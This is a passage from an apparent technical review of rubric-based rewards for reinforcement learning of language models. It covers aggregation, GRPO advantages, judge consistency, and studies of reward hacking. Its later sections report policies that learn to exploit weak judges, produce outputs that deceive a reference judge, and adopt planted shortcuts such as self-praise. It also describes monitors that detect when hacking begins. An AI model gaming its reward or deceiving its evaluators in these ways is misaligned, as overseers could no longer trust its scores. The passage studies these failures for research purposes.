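Researchers can also use known answers to select criteria. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (Sheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses mathematics problems to train one model as both policy and rubric writer. Its method, RLCER, rewards the policy's reasoning as well as its final answer. *EvoRubrics* (2026) also trains a policy and a rubric writer together, but as separate models.

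In RLCER, the model first solves a problem several times. The same model then gets a different prompt, which asks it to read the problem and one of its solutions and write criteria for good reasoning, such as avoiding tangents. It gives each criterion a positive or negative score. A separate frozen model checks every solution against every criterion. RLCER keeps a criterion only if some solutions meet it and others do not, and if the correlation between meeting it and reaching the correct answer is above 0.2.

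As a policy, the model earns +1 or −1 for its answer, plus up to 1 for meeting the criteria that pass. As a writer, it earns the share of its criteria that pass, plus a reward for correct formatting. This tests each criterion separately, whereas Rubric-ARM rewards or rejects the whole rubric at once. But the test is lenient, because with 16 solutions per problem, a criterion unrelated to correctness would pass roughly one time in five by chance.

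The gains over training on answers alone are small. Across seven tests of mathematics and general knowledge, the average score rose from 46.9 to 48.3 percent for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 42.1 to 42.9 percent for a 4-billion-parameter one. When Sheng and colleagues stopped rewarding the rubric writer for useful criteria, the criteria did not become more predictive during training, and they became easier for the policy to satisfy.

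The model also improved when it was rewarded only for its reasoning, using the rubric, and not for its answer. Random rewards produced no improvement. RLCER still depends on known answers because it uses them to choose the criteria. A poem or a letter has no known answer, and the researchers leave open whether the method would work for such tasks.

### Is the rubric responsible for the gain?

A system can become more accurate because its judge has improved, even if its rubrics contribute nothing. Testing for this requires running the trained judge with and without rubrics. Rubric-ARM and RUBRIC-ARROW keep the rubric in every ablation, so they cannot rule out this possibility. C2 comes closer to this test by giving trained rubrics to the free-form judge, but its ablations do not include its own judge without a rubric. C2's judge trained on nearly three times as many examples as the free-form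 judge, which may have made it better at judging in general.

Jia and colleagues avoid this confusion by leaving the judge unchanged and improving only the text of its guideline, so any gain must come from the text.

A rubric writer can also learn to produce rubrics that hint at the preferred response. C2 is the most exposed to this because its writer sees both responses and trains on the rubrics that push a judge hardest towards the label. The writer has no label in use, so a hint would in effect add the writer's own prediction to the judge's. C2 outperforms a vote with equal computation, which suggests that its rubrics do more than add another prediction of the same quality, but hiding the responses from the writer would test this more directly.

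Rubric-ARM's rubric writer is not given the responses, and its prompt forbids criteria that contain names, numbers or historical facts. These rules make it hard for a rubric to reveal an answer, but they also exclude facts that could help a judge catch an error. The writer can still learn patterns in the dataset's labels. If the labels usually favor detailed answers, a criterion asking for "specific, relevant details" would earn rewards even on prompts where a short answer is better.

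When a writer and a judge train together, they may also develop private conventions, in which a phrase affects that judge in a way its ordinary meaning would not. Researchers can test for this by giving the rubrics to a judge that took no part in the training. *EvoLM* (2026) compares a writer trained with one small judge, Qwen3-1.7B, with writers trained with five judges. With Qwen3-8B as the new judge, the best five-judge writer scored 66.1 percent on JudgeBench and the single-judge writer scored 63.4. On RewardBench 2, the single-judge writer was slightly ahead, at 62.4 percent against 61.9. Private conventions should give the single-judge writer an advantage with its own judge, but on JudgeBench the five-judge writers did better with that judge too. Training with several judges may therefore help by making the reward less noisy rather than by preventing private conventions.

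## How do verdicts on separate criteria become one reward?

A rubric can become a reward through explicit aggregation, in which a program computes a weighted sum of the judge's marks, or implicit aggregation, in which the judge gives one overall score. When researchers at Scale AI trained policies with both, the overall score worked better. Both methods produce many ties between responses and depend on the judge applying each criterion as written, which judges often fail to do.

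### Adding up the marks

Explicit aggregation usually means a weighted average, as in the example of the school letter. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) adapts the formula for rubrics with penalties, which are negatively weighted criteria for things a response should avoid. The program divides the weighted sum by the total of the positive weights only and raises any negative score to 0. If the letter rubric had a fourth criterion, "invents facts", with a weight of −5, the summary that promises free ice cream would score (10 − 5)/10 = 0.5 instead of 1.0. Once a response's score reaches 0, further faults don't lower it.

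With 16 responses per prompt and an average of 7.5 criteria per rubric, explicit aggregation takes 120 calls per prompt if each criterion is checked in a separate call, while implicit aggregation takes 16. However, explicit aggregation lets a developer see exactly which criteria lowered a response's score.

### A comparison in policy training

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, compared the two methods with rewards that use no rubric. They used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy on about 20,000 medical prompts, and another on about 20,000 science prompts. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini wrote the science ones, both with a reference answer to work from. GPT-4o-mini was the judge, and its reward took one of five forms:

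- a direct rating of the response from 1 to 10
- a rating from 1 to 10 in comparison with the reference answer
- explicit aggregation of four generic criteria, the same for every prompt
- explicit aggregation of the prompt's own rubric
- implicit aggregation of the prompt's own rubric, again from 1 to 10

Implicit aggregation gave the best policies overall. Its relative gains over the direct rating were up to 31 percent on HealthBench and 7 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. Its lead over the reference-based rating was small. The generic criteria did poorly, which Gunjal and colleagues attribute to the criteria not covering what each prompt requires.

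The researchers describe explicit weights as brittle and hard to tune. The signs of the weights may also have caused trouble. Explicit aggregation gives every pitfall criterion a weight of +0.9, on the assumption that its wording describes good behaviour, but the wording is inconsistent. One pitfall criterion, about solubility, describes a good answer that avoids a mistake. Another, about treating a patient's acidosis, describes a faulty answer that "does not mention the risks" of correcting the problem too quickly. A judge that read the acidosis criterion literally would reward the omission. This could matter because pitfalls make up 13 to 15 percent of the criteria. A judge that gives one overall score can infer what such a criterion is meant to achieve.

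A smaller experiment, with about 3,500 training prompts and 1,000 test prompts from HealthBench, gives exact scores:

| Reward | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Direct rating | 23.9 |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Implicit, rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| Implicit, rubric written by people | 34.8 |
| Implicit, rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9 |

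In the fairest comparisons, where both judges had the same information, the rubric improved on the direct rating by 8.1 points without reference answers and by 4.2 points with them. The rubric writer did not need to be stronger than the judge. Policies trained on rubrics written by the judge itself, GPT-4o-mini, scored 32.7 percent, and those trained on rubrics written by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 31.9 percent.

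These results show that a rubric beats a rating given without one, but they don't test rubrics against free-form reasoning. The prompts for both kinds of judge require only a rating, so neither judge reasons before its verdict. HealthBench also grades responses with rubrics, which favors policies trained on rubrics, and GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded the test. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is less open to these objections about grading because its questions have known answers.

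Gunjal and colleagues then varied the judge. These are the scores of the resulting policies on a medical test:

| Judge | Direct rating | Implicit, with rubric | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 25.3 | 27.9 | +2.6 |
| Qwen, 32B | 25.4 | 26.2 | +0.8 |
| Qwen, 14B | 24.9 | 25.0 | +0.1 |
| Qwen, 7B | 22.0 | 26.7 | +4.7 |

The researchers conclude that rubrics help small judges most and make the results more consistent across judges, but the evidence is weak. The smallest judge gained the most, but the next smallest gained almost nothing. The policies' scores spanned 2.9 points with rubrics and 3.4 without, a very small difference. With a rubric, the 7-billion-parameter judge produced a better policy than judges two and four times its size, so chance probably shifts these scores by a point or more.

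Gunjal and colleagues found a more regular pattern when they tested the judges themselves. They took 3,027 answers that clinicians had approved and had o3 write a worse version of each. Rubrics helped judges of every size pick the approved answer, and helped small judges most. Rubrics written from reference answers helped more than the others. But the reference was probably the approved answer itself, in which case those rubrics partly described the response the judge was supposed to pick.

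### What GRPO does with the scores

GRPO does not use a reward directly. It turns the reward rᵢ of each response into an advantage, which measures how the response compares with the others in its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and responses with a negative one less probable.

Suppose the policy writes four summaries of the school letter. One meets all three criteria and scores 1.0. Two are short and simple but leave out the closure, so they score 0.8 each. The last is the polished 80-word version, which scores 0.2. The mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the advantages are 1, 0.33, 0.33 and −1.67.

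The two summaries that leave out the closure have positive advantages because the polished summary lowers the average. Training therefore makes them more probable, even though they lack the letter's main point.

If all four summaries leave out the closure and score 0.8, every reward equals the mean, so all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. GRPO can correct a mistake only if some responses in the group avoid it.

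Under this formula, adding a constant to every reward in a group, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged. So dividing the rewards by the rubric's total weight, which puts different prompts on the same scale, has no effect on the advantages. A harsh judge that takes the same amount off every score doesn't change them either.

The formula also magnifies small differences. If three summaries score 0.80 and one scores 0.81, the advantages are −0.58 for each of the three and 1.73 for the other. The 0.01 gap, which could easily be noise in the judge's scores, has more influence than the complete summary's lead had in the earlier group.

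### Ties and saturation

Ties are common because a short list of yes-or-no criteria can produce only a few different scores. The letter rubric has eight combinations of marks but seven possible scores, because a summary that meets only the word limit gets 0.5, and so does one that meets only the other two criteria. An overall rating from 1 to 10 is also limited to ten values.

Ties also become more common as the policy improves. If each of n responses meets a criterion with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that all of them get the same mark is

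pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ

If each response independently meets a criterion with probability p, the chance that all 16 responses meet it is 19 percent when p is 0.9, 44 percent when p is 0.95, and 85 percent when p is 0.99. A criterion that nearly every response meets is saturated and has almost no further effect on training, however large its weight.

One remedy is to remove prompts that the policy already handles well. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues at Huawei, 2026) did this for a policy that answers questions about images. The untrained policy answered each question eight times, and the researchers kept the question only if at least one answer got no credit on an essential criterion. In one dataset, this left 9,551 of 38,870 questions and lowered the average starting score from 0.82 to 0.42.

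Finer marks can also separate responses, so RUBRIC-ARROW scores each criterion by the judge's confidence. But *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that confident judges give probabilities close to 0 or 1, which makes the marks almost yes-or-no again. The paper proposes a scoring curve that flattens only beyond the typical low and high scores of the current group.

Another approach normalises the scores on each criterion separately before weighting them, by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by the standard deviation. This prevents a criterion whose scores all fall in a narrow range from having little effect on the total, but it also changes the effective weights. If a share p of the group meets a yes-or-no criterion, the gap between a pass and a fail grows from 1 to 1/√(p(1 − p)). In a group of 16, that gap is 2 if half the responses pass and about 4.1 if only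 one does. A criterion that singles out one response therefore counts about twice as much as one that splits the group evenly, even if the judge singled out that response by mistake.

Yu and colleagues' method, RLR³, uses a more cautious form of rescaling. They developed it for criteria with partial scores, such as how closely a response matches the text in an image. A response with one wrong character and another with ten can both score above 0.9, so the difference hardly affects the total. RLR³ stretches the scores within each group:

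new score = ℓ + (u − ℓ) × (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

The lower limit ℓ is 0 if any response falls below a set threshold, and 0.5 otherwise. The upper limit u is 1 if any response is above the threshold, and 0.5 otherwise. With a threshold of 0.5, scores of 0.91, 0.95 and 0.99 become 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Without these limits, the best response would score 1 even if every response failed.

No form of rescaling can help when all the responses get the same mark on every criterion.

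### Criteria that nothing else should offset

The two summaries without the closure scored well because, in a weighted sum, meeting easier criteria can make up for missing a critical one. As an alternative, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes grouping criteria that must all be met. In the letter rubric, the word limit and the main point could form a single item with a weight of 7, which a summary would get only if it met both.

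RLR³ uses a stricter rule, called a gate. It labels each criterion as essential or additional, and the reward is zero if a response fails any essential criterion. It is also zero if the response only partly meets two or more of them. In this table, the word limit and the main point are essential, and each reward is followed by its GRPO advantage:

| Summary | Weighted sum | Grouped criteria | Gate |
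|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1.0 (1.00) | 1.0 (1.63) | 1.0 (1.73) |
| No closure, first | 0.8 (0.33) | 0.3 (−0.27) | 0 (−0.58) |
| No closure, second | 0.8 (0.33) | 0.3 (−0.27) | 0 (−0.58) |
| Polished, 80 words | 0.2 (−1.67) | 0 (−1.09) | 0 (−0.58) |

Grouping and gating both discourage summaries that leave out the closure, but gating creates more ties. If all four summaries left it out, the gate would give each a zero, while grouped criteria could still give a higher reward to the ones in simple language.

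When scores are rescaled, the gate can also reject a response that is almost as good as the best one. Suppose two essential criteria have partial scores, and a response gets 0.98 on both while the best response gets 0.99. After rescaling, the response has less than full marks on both, so the gate gives it nothing.

All these rules treat the criteria as separate pieces of evidence, and RRD's correlation-aware weights correct for criteria that overlap.

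### Letting a program check some of the criteria

Some criteria need little judgement. If a response should state the time shown on a clock, a program can compare the stated time with the correct one. RLR³ uses programs for such criteria and a judge for the rest.

For criteria checked by a program, a language model first finds the relevant value in the response. This model is not given the correct value, so it cannot copy it by mistake. A judge model scores the remaining criteria 0, 0.5 or 1. Neither model sees the image, because it might work out the answer from the image and credit the response with that answer.

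Yu and colleagues compared RLR³ with a reward that checks only the final answer. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen policy with each reward on three datasets and averaged its scores on 15 benchmarks. The average was 73.5 before training, 76.4 to 77.4 with the final-answer reward, and 77.7 to 78.2 with RLR³. The advantage of 0.8 to 1.7 points could come from the extra criteria, the rescaling or the gate. The comparison did not include a free-form judge.

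In an audit that isolated the effect of the program checks, the researchers wrote 1,000 faulty responses, including some with no final answer and some designed to fool the judge. Removing the programs barely changed accuracy on ordinary responses, which went from 95.0 to 95.3 percent. But undeserved credit rose from 11.5 to 15.1 percent on responses with no final answer, and from 18.0 to 21.2 percent on those designed to fool the judge.

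A program check is only as reliable as the model that extracts the value. On the deceptive responses, criteria with a program check gave undeserved credit 21.4 percent of the time, compared with 13.7 percent for criteria the judge scored itself.

### One criterion at a time or all at once

A judge may reach a different verdict on the same criterion when that criterion is part of a longer list. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, using six judges, 500 conversations and a simplified version of the 57 rules that OpenAI publishes for its models.

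In one conversation, a parent asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old. The response suggests a dose and says to try it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it had only the rule against giving regulated advice, but found none when it had all 57 rules.

Liao and colleagues call a judge inconsistent when its verdict on a full set of rules differs from the one its separate verdicts imply. For example, a judge that finds a violation of any single rule should also find that the response violates the set. The rate of inconsistency was roughly 10–30 percent with two rules and rose to 40–80 percent with all 57. Verdicts shifted significantly on 65–79 percent of the rules, depending on the judge, and nearly always towards leniency.

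The problem was that the judges' verdicts on individual rules had changed, not that the judges combined them badly. When a judge had to list a verdict on every rule before giving its overall verdict, the overall verdict almost always agreed with the list.

Inconsistency grows partly because of how Liao and colleagues measure it. Suppose a judge wrongly reports a violation in 2 percent of separate checks, with independent errors. It will report at least one false violation in about 4 percent of conversations with two rules and 68 percent with 57 rules. The separate verdicts may also be wrong. Many of the largest shifts were on rules such as "Be creative", which a judge may apply too strictly when it considers them alone. But judges also became more lenient on serious rules, such as preventing imminent harm.

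Structured prompting, which required a verdict on every rule, reduced inconsistency for Olmo 3, GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5.6 Luna but increased it for Muse Glimmer and Claude Haiku 5.5. Liao and colleagues give an example from this set-up in which a response tells a slightly drunk passenger to take the wheel from a drunker driver. GPT-OSS-120B judged that this encouraged illegal behaviour when given only the rule on illegal behaviour, but called it safe behaviour when given the full list of rules.

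Stating which rules take priority also gave mixed results, making three judges more consistent and two less consistent. This suggests that labelling a criterion "essential" will not ensure that a judge treats it as essential.

Further training worked better. Liao and colleagues trained Gemma 4 31B with GRPO, rewarding it when its verdict on the full set of rules matched the one implied by its original separate verdicts. Inconsistency fell from 70.9 to 37.5 percent on new conversations. The trained judge changed 36.4 percent of its verdicts on the full set but only 3.7 percent of its verdicts on single rules, and it reasoned at greater length. Because this training rewards agreement with the judge's own earlier verdicts, the training cannot correct mistakes in them. The researchers note that they could equally have trained the separate verdicts to match the full-set ones.

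Rewriting the rules helped without any change to the judge. An automated system revised the wording and added explicit priorities and exemptions. The two best versions made 17.8 and 21.4 percent of the conversations consistent and made 4.0 percent inconsistent.

Implicit aggregation always gives the judge the full list, so it is prone to this leniency. If a judge overlooks a fault, the faulty response gets the same credit as a sound one, and GRPO can't train the policy to avoid the fault. Liao and colleagues also cite a study by Pan and colleagues in which separate calls gave better verdicts on rubric criteria. Liao and colleagues did not train a policy with their judges, but *Rubrics as Rewards* did train policies, and implicit aggregation produced the better ones. The rubrics in that paper were much shorter than 57 rules, and its explicit aggregation had possible problems with weights and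 signs, so the two findings may not conflict.

### Verdicts that depend on the wording of the rubric

A judge's verdicts may also depend more on the wording of a criterion than on the response being judged. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, had the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 judge four models' responses to HealthBench conversations. They then trained a small classifier to predict each yes-or-no verdict from the criterion's text alone. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on "yes" verdicts and on "no" verdicts, was between 80 and 88 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

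That does not prove that the judge ignored the responses. Weak models fail some hard criteria nearly every time, and a classifier can learn to recognise those criteria from their wording. Such a pattern would do limited harm in GRPO, since every response to a prompt has the same rubric. A verdict that depends only on the wording adds the same amount to each reward and cancels out, so the criterion does not help to rank the responses, but it does not favour the wrong one either.

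Bagaria and colleagues tested the judge more directly by having another model write two responses for each criterion, one that met it and one that violated it. The judge got both verdicts right in 37.7 percent of 493 pairs, compared with the 25 percent expected from random verdicts. It gave both responses the same verdict in 44.4 percent of pairs and got both wrong in 17.8 percent. About 60 percent of its individual verdicts were correct. Its true accuracy may be somewhat higher, because some responses may not have met or violated the criterion as intended.

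In another test, the researchers kept the response the same and reversed the criterion. The verdict reversed in 16.8 percent of cases for one model's responses and 32.2 percent for another's. This test is less convincing because in most of the other cases, the judge failed the response under both versions, which can be correct. For example, a response that never mentions aspirin fails both "recommends aspirin" and "advises against aspirin".

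These results come from a single small judge, and stronger ones may apply criteria far better. But Gunjal and colleagues got their largest gain from rubrics with a Qwen judge of the same size. A judge that is right 60 percent of the time can provide a useful reward if its errors are random, because they average out over thousands of responses. Systematic errors remain, and the policy can learn to exploit them.

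### When attorneys compare whole documents

Even if a judge marks every criterion correctly, the total may be a poor measure of quality. Yang and colleagues tested this in JudgmentBench with 30 legal tasks, such as revising a contract clause or answering the arguments in a court brief. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote documents at three intended levels of quality. Practicing attorneys made 1,530 comparisons between documents and scored documents 1,539 times using rubrics written by legal experts. The rubrics awarded points for structure, style and substance, and deducted them for faults such as invented material.

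As reported earlier, the comparisons correlated with the intended order at 0.908, and the rubric scores at 0.150. The comparisons also took less than half the time. AI graders showed the same pattern, so the result is relevant to choosing a judge.

These correlations combine many judgements, and the gap is much smaller for single ones. A single comparison favored the document of higher intended quality 66.9 percent of the time, compared with 54.2 percent for rubric scores. Single judgements are closer to policy training, where each reward usually depends on one or a few judgements.

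The researchers created the intended quality levels by changing the prompt, after an attorney with more than 30 years of experience judged that this gave realistic differences. The main objection is that a prompt for a weaker document might mostly change its tone and organization, which readers notice at once, and leave most of the content that the rubric checks unchanged. If so, rubric scores should differ very little.

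The gap may also come from comparing pairs instead of scoring single documents, and a pairwise judge can use a rubric too. *SoK* still recommends rubrics for law exams, because a student can check and contest the mark on each criterion. A developer who wants to know why a policy earned a reward has a similar reason to prefer them. Comparing whole responses doesn't necessarily save computation. Comparing every pair among 16 responses takes 120 judgements, about as many as checking each response against seven or eight criteria.

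## Do rubrics make training steadier and harder to game?

Rubrics have not stopped policies from gaming their judges. In the most direct test, rubrics brought a small judge's scores closer to a stronger judge's, but policies trained with the small judge still learned to get high rewards for poor responses. Stronger judges, sharper criteria and criteria that change during training can delay or lessen the resulting decline in response quality. None of the studies below compares a policy trained with a free-form judge to one trained with a rubric-first judge that reasons just as much, so they don't show which style is harder to game.

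### Rubrics without reasoning, and reasoning without rubrics

At Meta and Yale, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained small judges to copy a larger one, then trained policies on the small judges' scores. The larger model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, served as the reference judge. It scored responses from 0 to 9, which gave about 164,000 training examples for judges built on Qwen3 models. Non-reasoning judges learned to give the score immediately. Reasoning judges first learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning, then practised with GRPO. If the reference judge's score was s, a predicted score ŝ earned

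1 − (ŝ − s)² / 81

An error of one point therefore costs about 0.01, and the largest possible error costs the whole reward.

Each trained judge then supplied the reward for training policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps. The reference judge periodically scored the policies' responses to 1,000 new prompts. The small judges were trained on the reference judge's scores, so a policy whose training reward rises while its reference score falls is exploiting its small judge's mistakes.

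This happened to every policy trained on a non-reasoning judge. Most eventually got the top score of 9 from their own judge, while their scores from the reference judge rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent it, and neither did a penalty for moving too far from the original policy.

Liu and colleagues then had the reference judge write a rubric for each prompt and gave these rubrics to the 14-billion-parameter judge. The table gives its agreement with the reference judge, measured by Krippendorff's alpha and multiplied by 100:

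| Non-reasoning judge | No rubric | With rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 41.73 | 60.90 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on the reference scores | 87.82 | 89.72 |

The rubrics helped the untrained judge a great deal and the trained one a little. The policies still hacked the reward much as they had without rubrics.

By contrast, when policies were trained with reasoning judges of only 4 or 8 billion parameters, their scores from the reference judge kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. But the policies earned these scores with outputs that deceived the reference judge, not with better answers.

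So reasoning changed which judges a policy could fool, and may not have made the policy any better. Two further experiments help explain this. In one, the researchers skipped the imitation stage and trained reasoning judges with GRPO alone. Agreement fell only from 85.94 to 85.10 for the smaller judge and from 89.34 to 85.99 for the larger one, but policies trained with these judges no longer did well with the reference judge and hacked the reward like the others. Imitating the reference judge's reasoning therefore seems to have been essential. It may also have passed on the reference judge's weaknesses, so that a policy that learned to exploit the trained judge could exploit the reference judge too.

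The other experiment varied the length of the reasoning. Judges that wrote about 43, 200 and 982 tokens reached agreement of 79.88, 85.99 and 89.34. Policies trained on the briefest judge hacked the reward most severely. Policies trained on the middle judge were better, but their average reference scores were lower than those of policies trained on the judge with the longest reasoning. Those top scores came from deceptive outputs, so the trend does not prove that longer reasoning leads to better answers.

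The study gave rubrics only to judges that scored without reasoning, so it compares rubrics with reasoning but doesn't test them together. A judge that reasons at length under a rubric might do better than either kind, or might be gamed in the same way. Testing this would take a lot of compute, because the reasoning judges already needed as many GPUs as the policy's training.

### Faults in the judging and faults in the rubric

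A policy can earn an undeserved reward in two ways. The judge may credit a criterion that the response does not meet, or the response may meet every criterion and still be bad. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by checking policies against a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

They trained one 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy on medical prompts and another on science prompts, each with a weak judge and then with a strong one. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority on 83 percent of criteria in medicine and 76 percent in science. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92 percent in both. All the judges used the same rubrics, so any difference between a judge's score and the panel's had to come from how they applied the criteria.

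To track undeserved credit, the researchers looked every 25 steps at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. They calculated

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel members reject / weight of all new credits

With the weak judge, the share of newly awarded credits that the panel judged wrong rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15 and 28 percent and did not rise. These figures are conservative because a credit counted as wrong only when all three panel members rejected it.

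HealthBench scores confirmed the difference in medicine. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the last checkpoint, where it scored 0.316.

The two judges made the same kinds of mistake, although the weak one made about seven times as many. In a third of the 53,447 cases, a criterion asked for two things and the judge accepted a response with only one. In others, the judge credited a claim that the response only implied, or accepted a response that was on topic but never made the required point. Rubric writers could prevent many of the mistakes on two-part criteria by putting only one requirement in each criterion.

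Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to detect the peak without a panel. They show the policy the rubric, let it write responses, and then measure how probable the same policy finds those responses with and without the rubric in view:

Δ = average of [log P(response | prompt) − log P(response | prompt and rubric)], per token

As the policy learns to do what the rubric asks without being prompted, Δ rises towards zero. In all four runs, Δ had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's scores and peaked within 100 steps of them. The weak judge's own scores rose almost to the end, so they couldn't be used to detect that peak.

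A better judge cannot correct a fault in the rubric. Qin and colleagues showed that an attacker can easily find such faults in generated rubrics, and Mahmoud and colleagues showed that ordinary training finds them too. In their medical run with the strong judge, panel models preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of prompts when they used the rubric, but the same models preferred the untrained policy on 78.4 percent when they judged without it.

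The panel also rated specific qualities on a seven-point scale. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The rubrics put 90.2 percent of their weight on what a response should contain and 8.6 percent on correctness or what it should avoid. After training, the policy met 42.5 percent of the criteria for what to contain, up from 27.6 percent, but a slightly smaller share of those for correctness or what to avoid. Its responses also grew longer and contained more false claims.

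Overall quality, rated without a rubric, fell less with the stronger judge. In medicine it fell by 0.95 points with the strong judge and 2.26 with the weak one, and in science by 0.31 and 1.65.

These results are a serious warning about using rubrics as rewards, but they do not show that a free-form judge would have trained a better policy. The rubric-free judges only compared finished policies, and a policy trained on their judgments might have learned to exploit their preferences instead. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each set-up only once and found only a correlation between one-sided rubrics and lower quality. The results do suggest an easy precaution for anyone who trains on a rubric, which is to check the policy periodically with judges that have not seen the rubric.

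### Planting a bias to see when hacking begins

Real judges have many biases at once, and nobody knows exactly when a policy begins to exploit one. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved both problems with CHERRL, a test environment in which they add a known bias to the reward:

training reward = rubric score + 0.5 × b

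Here b is 1 if the response has a chosen feature and 0 otherwise. The feature is a particular word, a phrase that wishes the reader well, a certain format, or praise of the response itself. Because the researchers record the rubric score separately, they can see when reward starts to rise because of the bonus rather than better responses. They say hacking has begun once the gap between reward and rubric score is large enough and the feature is common enough among high-scoring responses.

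They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy in eight settings, and hacking appeared in six. The table gives the step at which it began:

| Planted bias | Instruction following | Medical conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 116 | 91 |
| Good wishes | No hacking | 68 |
| Particular format | 301 | No hacking |
| Self-praise | 478 | 460 |

A policy finds a shortcut sooner when the shortcut is more strongly associated with good answers. The researchers measured this association in the first 60 steps, before any hacking, by dividing the odds of the shortcut appearing in successful responses by the odds in unsuccessful ones. For self-praise the ratio was 0.53 and 0.57, meaning it was more common in bad answers, so ordinary training discouraged it. In the three cases where the policy found the shortcut fastest, the ratio was between 0.91 and 1.09. Six cases are too few to establish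 a rule, though the pattern held when the researchers changed the size of the bonus.

Once hacking began, the shortcut usually spread quickly. The required format spread most slowly. The untrained policy produced it only 66 percent of the time when asked, compared with at least 95 percent for the other features. Training with the self-praise bonus lowered the policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without a planted bias raised it to 47.4.

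Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent to find where hacking began in training logs. The agent compares early responses with late ones, guesses what the shortcut might be, and narrows down when it appeared. It found all six cases, with an average error of 20 steps. Simpler monitors that read each step separately missed three of the six, probably because self-praise in a single answer looks harmless unless one sees that nearly all the answers have begun to include it.

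CHERRL shows that a sound rubric offers little protection if anything else in the reward is easier to earn. It cannot show whether a rubric makes a judge less biased, because its bonus is separate from the rubric score and no rubric could have removed it.

### Separating excellent responses from good ones

As a policy improves, more of its responses meet the whole rubric, and the judge must tell very good responses apart. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that mistakes at this upper end cause most reward hacking. Their argument starts from the policy that makes the best trade-off between a reward r and staying close to the original policy π₀:

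π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

A smaller β allows training to push harder. Suppose that true quality is a response's rank among the original policy's responses, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Suppose also that the reward runs evenly from 0 to 1 but puts some responses in the wrong order. If q(u) is the true quality of the response with reward u, the trained policy's average quality is

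∫ q(u) e^(u/β) du / ∫ e^(u/β) du, with both integrals from 0 to 1

The exponential gives far more weight to responses with high rewards. With β = 0.2, the top tenth gets 40 percent of the weight and the bottom tenth gets 0.4 percent. With β = 0.1, the top tenth gets 63 percent.

In an extreme case where a judge reverses the order of the best 40 percent of responses, hard training drives the policy towards responses at the 60th percentile, because those now get the highest reward. Hard training still leads to the best responses if the judge reverses the worst 40 percent instead. Real rubrics are more likely to produce ties than a full reversal, and GRPO only approximates the theory's ideal policy, so the theory can help identify where accuracy matters but can't predict the results of training.

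To score the best responses more accurately, GPT-4.1 compares two strong responses to the same prompt and adds or revises criteria to capture the difference. The method then scores all the responses with the new rubric, takes the best two, and repeats. In the experiments, "good" responses came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the diverse set from several strong models.

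Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on each kind of rubric. The first three columns give the percentage of prompts on which GPT-4.1 preferred the trained policy to Qwen3-8B, the post-trained model from the same family. The last two give the rubric's accuracy in scoring the stronger response in a pair above the weaker one, with ties counted as wrong.

| Source of the rubric | General | Health | Finance | Stronger pairs | Weaker pairs |
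|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone | 31.3 | 21.7 | 37.2 | 40.3 | 66.2 |
| One good pair | 33.5 | 22.4 | 39.1 | 42.2 | 67.9 |
| One great pair | 36.8 | 26.5 | 42.2 | 45.8 | 66.7 |
| Four great pairs | 38.7 | 31.4 | 48.9 | 49.2 | 68.9 |
| Four great, diverse pairs | 39.7 | 34.4 | 49.6 | 47.9 | 69.8 |

Better responses led to better rubrics and better policies in all three domains. In longer runs on health and finance, policies trained on the prompt-only rubric or on a rubric refined with one pair peaked early and then declined rapidly. Refining the rubric with four diverse pairs delayed the decline considerably but did not prevent it.

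GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and chose the winners. Zhang and colleagues used the same model for both so that differences between two models' preferences would not confound the results, but this means the win rates measure GPT-4.1's preferences. HealthBench, which uses physicians' criteria, is a more independent check, and the score there rose from 0.300 with the prompt-only rubric to 0.351 with the best one. The study did not include a baseline judge without a rubric. RRD, the later method that repeatedly splits criteria, outperformed such a baseline in training.

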